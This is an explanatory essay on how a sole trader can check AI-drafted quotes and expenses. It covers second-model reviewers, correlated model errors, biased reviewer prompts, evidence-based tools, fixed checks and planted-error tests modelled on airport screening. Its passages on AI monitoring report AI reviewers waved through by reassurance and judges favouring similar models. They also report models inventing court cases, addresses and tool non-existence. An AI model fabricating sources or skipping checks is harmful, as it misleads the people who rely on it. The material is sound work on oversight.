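There is also some evidence that people who consult a second AI get more answers right. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave the wrong answer to three of them. A browser extension recorded which other pages they opened. Consulting further AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, predicted more correct answers, while ordinary web search did not.

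That comparison favoured AI. Yazan and colleagues chose the wrong answers from misleading search results, so people who searched the web would have found the same mistakes. They also sampled their chatbot until it had given both a right and a wrong answer to each question, so a second chatbot had a fair chance of getting it right. And since participants chose for themselves whether to consult anything else, those who asked another AI may have been better at such questions anyway.

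### What AI reviewers catch

Planting errors in papers tests AI reviewers more directly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, then had AI systems review the papers. The systems included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table gives most of the results.

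| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | Under $0.01 |
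| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and all three developers have released newer models since, so the exact ranking matters little. Litvak also warns against reading anything into gaps of a few errors. Litvak used another AI to identify which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of its results. But a research group at the University of Chicago got a similar result with papers from eight subject areas. Its best system found 71.6% of the planted errors.

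All the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the improvement came from combining different systems. But authors would have many comments to sort through. GPT-5.5 made about 51 per paper in its better run and 70 in the other. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and since the papers had flaws of their own, nobody knows how many of the extra comments were right.

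The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask for that statement, but no system pointed out that it was missing. The reply that fails to mention the danger of a yellow flame has the same kind of fault. The engineer can make such an omission easier to find by giving the reviewer the customer's email and her own list of warnings that every reply must include, to compare the reply with. This may not be enough, because in an earlier test that Litvak mentions, AbsenceBench, models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of the document.

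### Does the reviewer have to be a different model?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a model's reviews of its own texts with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's cheaper, lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models now have successors. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten set-ups.

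On average, one review by Claude in a fresh session found 27% of the planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40%, depending on whether it also saw the original request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, found 20% to 24%, so it gave no advantage over Claude even though it came from another developer.

In Song's main result, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude in separate sessions found 64 (42.7%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

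The size of the gap is also uncertain. Across repeated runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the headline figures are the best result for each type of pair. The scoring program relied partly on Korean keywords, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the first run, so it may have found more errors than the program counted.

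The type of text also seemed to matter. On the tutorials, every set-up with a different model scored higher than every set-up with the same model, on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. On code, Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session scored highest. A boiler quote is more like a tutorial than a program, so the engineer has a slight reason to use a different model. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

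### Errors that both models miss

People who use two reviewers often multiply their miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent, so that an error missed by one model is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If one model misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%, multiplying gives 0.5%, or one error in 200. Models usually have correlated errors, meaning that they share mistakes more often than chance would predict, so more than 0.5% of errors will usually get past both. In the worst case, the weaker model catches nothing that the better one misses, and 5% of errors get past both.

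Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example, a correlation of 0.26 raises the share that both models miss from 0.5%, the product of the two miss rates, to 2.2%.

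The planted-error tests support this. In the run of Song's study that produced the 56.7% figure, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Multiplying those miss rates predicts that 54 errors would be missed by both models, but 65 were, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. Multiplying is even less accurate with more reviewers. Litvak gives catch rates for 11 set-ups, some of which used the same model with different settings. If their misses had been independent, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all 11, but at least seven in 100 did.

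Two papers from 2025 measured how alike models' mistakes are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had both got wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so careful people would probably also match more than a third of the time. But the reason for the matches makes no difference to someone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

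Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the fact that accurate models agree a great deal just because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. The similarity score measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

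similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed on 88% of the questions, the score would be 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can score up to 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness and explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. A judge also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

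Both papers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. An owner who upgrades both her models should therefore see fewer errors from each, but the two may have a larger share of the remaining errors in common.

Choosing models from different families, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, does little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether a fixed set of claims was true. In one version of the analysis, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs, and in a second version the different-family pairs did worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged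 from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of specific models mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

This follows from the formula, because its first part, p₁p₂, depends only on how often each model is wrong, and a lower correlation does not reduce it. A less accurate model from another family can easily add more errors than its independence removes. The study carries over only loosely to reviewing a quote, because the models had to give an immediate verdict on a single claim and, for the comparison of families, Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity rather than from written answers. Still, the study suggests that the engineer should consider how good a reviewer is before considering who made it.

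### What the reviewer hears about the draft

A good reviewer may still do a poor job if the owner tells it the draft is probably fine. Lijo, whose formulas for checking time appeared earlier, also tested this with AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures and at most one planted error, by looking up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so a full check of nine lookups was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

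In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it looked something up for every brief and no errors got through. When Lijo said that the drafter was wrong only 3% of the time, the reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of the 40. Nine of the 12 errors got through, so 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong.

Lijo added an instruction to the prompt to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but seven errors still got through, which is not clearly different from nine. In 26 of these 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

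At a 3% error rate, the prices in the instructions made a full check not worth doing, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The reviewer was following the arithmetic it had been given, so the experiment is not evidence that AI models trust each other in the way that people trust machines. It also tested only one model. An owner is unlikely to state an error rate and a price list, but she might well write "this is usually fine, just give it a quick look". That would plausibly have a similar effect, though this is only a guess.

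Leaving out the reassurance is safer than trying to correct for it. When Lijo said nothing about the drafter's record, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 briefs. Lijo also cites a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which AI models reviewed code with misleading descriptions. Removing the descriptions restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning the models about them did not.

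The same experiment is the best evidence that a reviewer needs sources. Lijo limited how many lines the reviewer could look up and gave it 25 faulty briefs at each limit. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, eight with one, 12 with three, and all 25 with nine. The planted figures came from real accounts or looked as if they did, so careful reading alone could not expose them. A reviewer without the merchant's price list would find it just as hard to spot last year's boiler price in a well-written quote.

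### Settling the flags

Somebody still has to decide whether each of an AI reviewer's objections is right. Suppose the engineer has it review 100 quotes, of which 10 contain an error. It catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the good quotes. She gets 15 flags, of which six are real and nine are false alarms. Four errors remain among the 85 quotes it passed.

To settle a flag, she has to open a price list or phone the merchant, which we assume takes 10 minutes. The table compares three ways of handling the 100 quotes, using the earlier assumptions that she takes 4 minutes on average to find an error and 6 to fix it, and that a missed error costs her 246.

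| What the engineer does | Her working time | Escaped errors | Total time, including later losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every quote for 7 minutes, with no AI reviewer | 12.8 hours | 1.7 | 19.6 hours |
| Settles the AI's flags and sends the rest unread | 3.1 hours | 4 | 19.5 hours |
| Settles the flags and reads the other 85 quotes for 4 minutes each | 9.2 hours | 1.4 | 15.0 hours |

If she only checks the quotes the AI flags, she seems to save a lot of time, but dealing with the extra errors takes almost exactly as much time as she saved. The reviewer is worth having if it lets her read the remaining quotes more quickly. Even this is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that she finds the errors the AI missed as easily as any others. If they are harder to spot, she will miss more. She may also read a quote less carefully than she should once an AI has passed it.

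As the drafts improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If only two of the 100 quotes were wrong, the same reviewer would raise about 11 flags, of which one would be real.

The 60% and 10% are invented, and Song's results suggest that real reviewers can be noisier. At most about a third of the reviewers' comments in any set-up matched a planted error, though some of the others may have identified real faults that nobody had planted. The reviewers' ratings were little help in choosing which comments to read first, because the models from other developers rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the comments that matched no planted error. About 9% of the unmatched comments seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most often, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer might similarly tell the engineer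 that a boiler launched last month does not exist.

She can settle that flag at once, because she fitted one on Tuesday. Whether she can settle the harder flags depends on what she has to check. If the reviewer flags that three lines add up to £2,275 and not £2,725, she needs only a calculator. If it flags the boiler's price as out of date, she needs the merchant's list. If it flags a missing gas warning, she needs expertise, which she has.

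Tax is more difficult. If the reviewer flags the customer's lunch as an expense she can't claim, she may still be able to settle it by reading the short rule on the tax authority's website. She only lacked a reason to suspect the entry, and giving her one is the most useful thing a second model can do for someone without expertise. That isn't enough when the rule calls for judgement. If one model classes work on her workshop roof as a repair and another classes it as an improvement, the official guidance may not settle it. She then has a good question for an accountant, but she shouldn't pick the answer that sounds more confident or more pleasant. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers more often when a chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

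Asking a third model to break the tie does not solve the problem, since it may make the same mistake as either of the first two. Owens and colleagues describe how this leaves verification to the people least equipped to do it. In a few of their cases, people posted the AI's advice on Reddit for others to criticise, which at least brought in human readers, although nobody vouched for their knowledge either.

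The engineer can check a model without any expertise by asking in one session whether it is true that the lunch is an allowable expense, and in another whether it is true that it is not. If the model answers yes both times, one of the answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims in this way to detect errors that two models shared. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set of claims. For the remaining errors, at least one model's answers showed no sign of a problem. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is right, though a contradiction is a good reason to look further.

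### How to ask for a review

The evidence supports a fairly specific way of using a second model, though some parts of it rest on much firmer ground than others.

The engineer should start a fresh session for the review. This may help only a little, since a single review in the original conversation did about as well as one in a fresh session in Song's study. But a repeated review in the original conversation scored significantly lower than a fresh one, so she should at least avoid asking the same chat for a second review.

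She should choose a capable model, preferably from another developer, though research on both points is limited. In the studies by Litvak and Song, stronger models generally found more planted errors than lightweight ones, but it remains uncertain whether changing developer helps in itself. At the prices Litvak paid, the best general model cost 30 cents for a whole research paper, so the engineer has little reason to use a weaker one to save money on a two-page quote.

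She should give the reviewer the merchant's price list, the relevant pages of the manual and the customer's original message. Lijo's experiment directly supports providing sources, at least for checking figures. The benefit of including the customer's message is inferred from the omissions that Litvak's systems missed. Including it probably does little harm, since GPT-5.4 scored about the same with or without the original request in Song's study.

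She should not tell the reviewer how good the drafts usually are. Lijo tested this with numerical error rates, so applying the finding to casual remarks is an inference. She should also ask the reviewer to list each problem with the exact source passage to check, and to leave the quote unchanged, because rewriting it would turn false alarms into new errors. None of these studies tested that form of request with an owner who has to settle the flags. It is meant to give her a passage to look up instead of a judgement she may be unable to make. She has to open the source herself, because a model can invent a passage, as ChatGPT invented the court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

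She can also test her own reviewer before relying on it. Suppose she takes 40 old quotes she knows are correct, puts one error into each of 20, and has the reviewer check each quote in a separate session. If it catches 12 of the 20 errors, its true catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. If it flags two of the 20 correct quotes, its false-alarm rate is probably between 1% and 32%. These ranges are wide, but they are narrow enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from one that finds almost nothing or objects to everything. Mistakes the AI has actually made are better test cases than invented ones, which may be easier to find.

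## Can tools make checking cheap and still real?

Even if a second AI model reviews her quotes, the heating engineer still has to resolve the problems it flags and read the drafts it passes. Better tools could shorten that work. But a tool can also save time by letting her approve quotes without really checking them, and she might not notice that she is no longer checking.

### When approval is hollow

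Oversight is hollow if a person approves the outputs without raising the catch rate, regardless of her intentions or the time she spends. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, for example, adding the human testers to the AI classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so their oversight was close to hollow as a second layer.

A catch rate can mislead on its own, because someone who rejects every tenth quote unread will stop about a tenth of the faulty ones. The engineer should therefore compare how often she stops faulty quotes with how often she stops correct ones. If she checks 20 quotes with a planted error and 20 without, and stops 12 of the faulty quotes and two of the correct ones, she is telling them apart. If she stops only three of the faulty quotes and two of the correct ones, she has no evidence that she is doing better than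 chance.

The same person can be an effective check on some errors but not on others. The engineer notices a boiler that is too small for the house, but her approval of the expense sheet doesn't stop the customer's lunch from going through as an allowable expense. A tool that lets her approve expenses faster would save her time without making her better at catching that error.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

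A checking tool can mark a price as correct, or it can show the engineer the merchant's current price and let her decide. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

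The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with it as a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the verdict was to be right. For the 280 sentences where 62% of the runs or fewer agreed, they used people's verdict instead.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Individual people without help | 75.1% |
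| Majority vote of several people without help | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority vote of people on its 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, when those people saw search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People did worse than the AI overall but better on the 280 uncertain sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The 89.3% figure may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

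They also compared nine ways of showing people the AI's work. On the uncertain sentences, only showing the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict clearly improved accuracy. This evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. People who saw the verdict with either the confidence score or the reasoning over-relied on the verdict, and did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

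In a later round, when people had more experience, unaided individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, and the search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made experienced people less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since the higher figure comes from a round open to people who had taken part before.

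A sole trader doesn't have several colleagues to vote, and usually has no tool that answers every question 50 times. Individuals given the evidence judged 73.3% of the uncertain sentences correctly, so one person judging those sentences would have raised overall accuracy to about 89.6%. People in that round judged about 14 sentences an hour, so the 280 sentences would take one person about 20 hours. That would yield 36 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or one for every 33 minutes of work. This would be a good use of the engineer's time for errors that each take up four hours of her time, but not for mistakes in social media posts.

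An AI tool can also set out the case for and against each option instead of giving a single verdict. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany, who had to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each one broke. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a reason, another saw pros and cons for several laws, and a third had no AI.

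Each person with AI help received misleading advice on one of two illegal posts. On that post, 74% of those who saw pros and cons chose the right law, compared with 46% of those who saw a recommendation. The advantage of pros and cons was largest when the AI favoured a law that was wrong but plausible. The test was demanding because the researchers had given the wrong law the stronger arguments.

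When the AI was right, the recommendation led to slightly more correct decisions than pros and cons did (87% against 82%), though this could be chance, and the typical decision took about half a minute less. If the accuracy differences when the AI was right and when it was wrong are both real, pros and cons produce more correct decisions overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. The engineer's quotes are wrong 10% of the time, so she would gain little from seeing pros and cons on every line. They would be more useful for a tax question where she already has reason to doubt the AI.

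Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two opposing arguments. This didn't mislead people when the AI was wrong, but it was no better than giving them no help. The arguments contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored them.

Showing users the evidence an AI retrieved doesn't help them notice a relevant fact that is missing from it if they don't already know that fact. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows food scientists the retrieved evidence before the AI's answer. The six researchers who tried it could trace some errors to their source, but they could not check for such omissions. If the engineer's tool retrieves the VAT rules for boilers but not the exception that applies to her customer, she will see a genuine source that supports the wrong rate.

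### Sources and confidence scores

Some tools attach a source and a confidence score to each answer so that the user can concentrate on the doubtful ones. *The Checking Problem* measured how much reviewing this could save. Four AI models did six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund, reconciling accounts and summarising long filings. The study calculated how much of the output someone would have to inspect, starting with the least confident answers, to leave at most 1% of items wrong. It set the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the rest.

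| Set-up | Share to review | Set-ups that stayed within the 1% limit | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With sources and confidence scores | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, after the model checks its own answer | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

A reviewer has to check every answer from the plain tool because it gives no basis for choosing which ones to skip. Adding sources and confidence scores halves the work, but errors then sometimes exceed the limit.

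Self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer against the source and corrects it, didn't detectably improve accuracy. It kept within the error limit in one fewer of the 20 set-ups, a difference that could easily be chance. It did make the quotations a little more reliable. It also took 2.3 times as long as a plain answer, but that hardly matters to someone who sends 20 price quotes a week.

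These calculations involved no human participants and assume that a reviewer corrects every error she inspects. With sources and confidence scores, about five items in 100 were wrong. Suppose one of those errors is in the half that nobody reviews and four are in the half that the engineer reads. If she catches 75% of the four, two errors per 100 items go uncorrected instead of one.

The scores also varied in quality. On summaries of real fund documents, a randomly chosen correct statement would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The engineer should therefore ignore the scores when she reads an AI's summary of a boiler manual. For other work, she can note the tool's score whenever she finds a mistake. If the mistakes score as high as everything else, she shouldn't use the scores to decide what to skip.

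### Checks that need no judgement

Ordinary software can do some checks by fixed rules, without AI. It costs almost nothing to run and checks the twentieth quote as thoroughly as the first. It can also be better than AI at the same checks. In *The Checking Problem*, models correctly worked out whether an account's closing balance followed from its transactions about 80% of the time, and one model did no better than chance at saying whether the figures matched. Yet all four models extracted facts from fund documents perfectly. It would be sensible to have the AI read the numbers and a spreadsheet add them up.

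| Fixed check for the engineer | What the software compares | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of the lines with the stated total | A missing line |
| Price | Each price with the merchant's current list | The right price for the wrong boiler |
| Date | The proposed date with her calendar | A two-day job booked for one day |
| Quotation | Each quoted clause with the text of the manual | A real clause that does not apply |
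| Danger words | The customer's email with her list, such as "yellow flame" and "smell of gas" | A danger described in other words |

The quotation check is useful even when the AI has been given the document. In *The Checking Problem*, about 7% to 8% of the passages that models cited from real fund documents were not in those documents. The danger-word check is the only one in the table that addresses omissions, because it examines the customer's email as well as the AI's draft.

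Accounting and legal work have similar checks. Bookkeeping software can reject an entry if its debits and credits don't match, and a bank reconciliation compares the books with a record that the AI did not write. The customer's lunch passes both checks because she did pay for it and the amount is correct. For legal documents, a database search can confirm that each cited case exists.

Fixed checks also depend on the material they compare. If the merchant's price list is out of date, the engineer's price check will keep approving last year's price. In *The Checking Problem*, a fifth of the apparently false quotations were false alarms caused by converting the documents to another format. One of the study's own answer keys was also wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third that had made the same mistake as the key appeared perfect. Every automatic check passed, and the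 error was found only because a result looked implausible.

Suppose fixed checks halve the error rate to 5% before she reads the quotes. As with a more accurate AI, she could read for less time and let no more errors through than before, which would save her over seven hours in eight weeks. Or she could keep reading for 7 minutes and halve the errors she misses, from 2.7 to 1.3. Both estimates are optimistic, because the remaining errors are the ones software can't recognise, and they are probably harder for her to find too.

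She may also read less carefully once she sees that a quote has passed. Jain and colleagues' results suggest showing her the list price next to the quoted price instead of a green tick. They did not test this for fixed checks, but the results may still apply because a tick also gives her a verdict.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Limiting what an AI can do reduces the harm from errors the engineer misses, but does not increase the share of errors she catches. The argument for such limits is based more on arithmetic than on trials.

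Suppose her email tool sends replies without her reading them, and one in 50 grants a discount it shouldn't. If each mistake loses her £200 and a few minutes, together equivalent to 246 minutes of her work, the two mistakes in every 100 replies lose her about eight hours. If the software blocks any discount over £25, each mistake loses her the equivalent of 36 minutes, and the same two mistakes lose her a little over an hour. Reading every reply to look for wrong discounts is then no longer worth her time, because more than 13% of the replies would have to contain one.

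The discount cap has to be a setting in the software, because an AI may not follow an instruction to keep discounts small. Requests above the limit can wait for her approval. She will then see a few unusual requests instead of many harmless ones, which should make it easier to think about each one.

A tool that saves drafts instead of sending them gives its user a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm. But if she sends 30 drafts each evening without reading them, she isn't checking anything, and the tool only delays the messages.

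Delays have the same weakness, since they help only if someone notices the mistake in time. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send", which is long enough to notice a wrong address but not a wrong price. Holding the AI's replies until the evening would let her read them all together, but a customer with a yellow flame can't wait that long, so an email that contains one of her danger words should alert her by phone at once.

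Undo works well inside her own records, where she can reverse a wrongly categorised expense months later, provided she finds it before she files her tax return. It works badly once another person has acted on the mistake. She can't make a customer forget a low price, and she can't undo a boiler order if the merchant won't take the boiler back. For orders, a spending cap on the payment card that the tool uses is safer, because it works even if she doesn't notice the mistake.

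### False bombs in real luggage

None of these tools shows the engineer whether her own checking is real. For decades, airports have had a way to test this in their security screeners. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues.

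A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener must re-examine the image without it, in case the bag holds a real weapon. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners who miss a false threat also get a message. In the European Union, those who miss too many must take extra training.

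Screeners' results on false threats reflect how well they find real weapons. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Those who found more of these also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. About 100 false threats per screener were enough to compare screeners reasonably reliably, as long as the images were not too easy.

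Some of the false threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. About a third looked wrong in some way, for instance because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay in plain view on a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners were tested. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage were easier to find, but without this clue the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

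The tests are also useless if nobody collects the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration make sure its staff at each airport submitted complete data.

### Do planted errors make people more careful?

Airports also hope that false threats will keep screeners alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they increased false alarms.

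Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added planted targets to the real ones as students searched screens of letters. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear change in false alarms. But in another, students looked for the letters T and O, and planting only one of them did not help students find the other. By the same logic, planting wrong prices in the engineer's quotes would not help her notice a missing gas warning.

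In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planted cases with having two people read every image. The participants, who were not radiologists, looked for artificial tumours in simulated scans. With planted cases, they found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, and they took longer over images with nothing in them. Chen and Howe concluded that planted cases were unlikely to make people better at telling tumours from harmless shapes, and advised against a clinical trial.

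More false alarms are less of a problem for the engineer. She loses ten minutes to each one and four hours to each missed error, so she would gain from being more suspicious even if she got no better at telling good quotes from bad ones.

Even so, planting errors is a time-consuming way to become more alert. In the experiment with the 7.6-point gain, Becker and colleagues added one planted target for every three real searches. At that rate, her 20 quotes a week would need nearly seven fake ones, which would take her 40 minutes to read. If her catch rate rose by as much as the students' did, she would catch about 0.15 more errors a week, which would save her 36 minutes. Planted errors are more useful to her as a test, which requires far fewer of them.

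### Planting errors without causing them

The false bomb in airport screening is safe because it exists only in the picture. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment likewise existed only on the screen. A quoting tool could do the same by showing the engineer an altered copy of a quote and keeping the original elsewhere. Whether she approves or rejects the copy, ordinary software would block it from being sent, tell her what the error was and record the result.

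She would then have to review the original as usual, because she might have missed a real mistake in it while dealing with the planted one. The tool should give her feedback only on planted errors, because the results of Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation that nothing was wrong may make her slower to suspect a problem.

Some risks would remain. She might copy a false price into a text message before she presses either button, or remember it when the customer rings. She might also start to dismiss real errors as tests. A tool that plants errors in completed jobs avoids the first risk, since nobody is waiting for those quotes. However, she may recognise the job.

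With one planted error a week, she would need almost two years to reach the 100 that airports need to compare screeners. But she only needs to know whether her checking is real. If she catches 15 of the first 20, her true catch rate is probably between 51% and 91%. That range is wide, but it rules out hollow oversight as long as she seldom stops correct quotes.

She can run a rougher version now, without special software. She takes the 40 old quotes she prepared to test her AI reviewer, has someone else shuffle them in a folder with no customer addresses, waits until she has forgotten the errors, and gives each quote her usual six minutes. This takes four hours, so she might start with half of them. Because she will know it is a test, she will probably read more carefully than on a working evening and is likely to catch more errors than usual. If she still does badly, her everyday checking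 is probably worse.

A business owner who works alone can't write her own test with planted mistakes for subjects she doesn't understand, because she would plant only mistakes she already knows how to recognise. For her expenses, she could ask an accountant to put ten wrong entries into an old expense sheet for her to check. If she finds none of them, her catch rate for such errors is almost certainly below 26%, and a tool that lets her approve the sheet faster won't raise it.

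## When is a quick check by the owner not enough?

If an owner checks an expense sheet containing ten planted errors and finds none of them, she needs help from a person or tool that can recognise them. A quick check is also not enough if a mistake would do lasting harm to someone else, or if the law requires a proper review however rarely the AI is wrong.

### Errors the owner can't recognise

Giving up AI for a task is safer only if the owner does the work better alone. The heating engineer prices boilers well, so she could go back to writing quotes by hand. But if she doesn't know the tax rule on entertaining customers, she will claim the lunch whether she or the AI fills in the sheet.

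The owner doesn't need an accountant to go through every receipt, because mistakes about which expenses are allowable repeat. An AI that files one customer lunch as allowable will probably file the next one the same way. She could list the 15 kinds of expense she claims, with an example of each, and pay an accountant for an hour to mark the wrong ones. She can then give the corrected list to the AI and use it for her own checks.

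Whether that hour is worth the money depends on whose losses she counts. Suppose she wrongly claims 40 lunches a year at £30 each. At a combined income tax and National Insurance rate of 26%, she underpays by £312 a year. If HMRC finds four years of this, she owes £1,248 in tax, plus interest and a carelessness penalty of up to 30% (£374). The accountant might charge £120. HMRC may never check, so an owner who counted only her own losses might choose to save the £120, but she would still owe the tax.

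Other checks cost almost nothing because another person or system already keeps its own record or applies its own rules.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | A payment entered twice or left out | A real payment in the wrong tax category |
| Automatic checks in an online tax return | An empty box, or figures that conflict | A plausible figure that breaks a tax rule |
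| Customer's confirmation of a quote | A forgotten radiator, or a price that is too high | A price that is too low, or a danger the customer doesn't know about |

Customers will probably notice more if the engineer asks about specific details, such as whether they want the old tank removed, than if she asks them to confirm that the quote is correct.

She could also ask strangers online. Owens and colleagues studied 153 Reddit threads about AI legal advice, and in 30 of them (19.6%) the writer asked other users about the AI's advice while there was still time to change course. In 17.3% of the threads, the writer described verifying the advice independently, which could mean asking another model, consulting a professional or looking up an authoritative source.

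People who posted about a clear result reported about 20 good outcomes for every bad one. That is weak evidence that checking is unnecessary, because people choose which stories to post and nobody confirmed the results. One user nearly failed to deliver court papers to the other side after the AI invented a court's address. The court's website would have shown the error.

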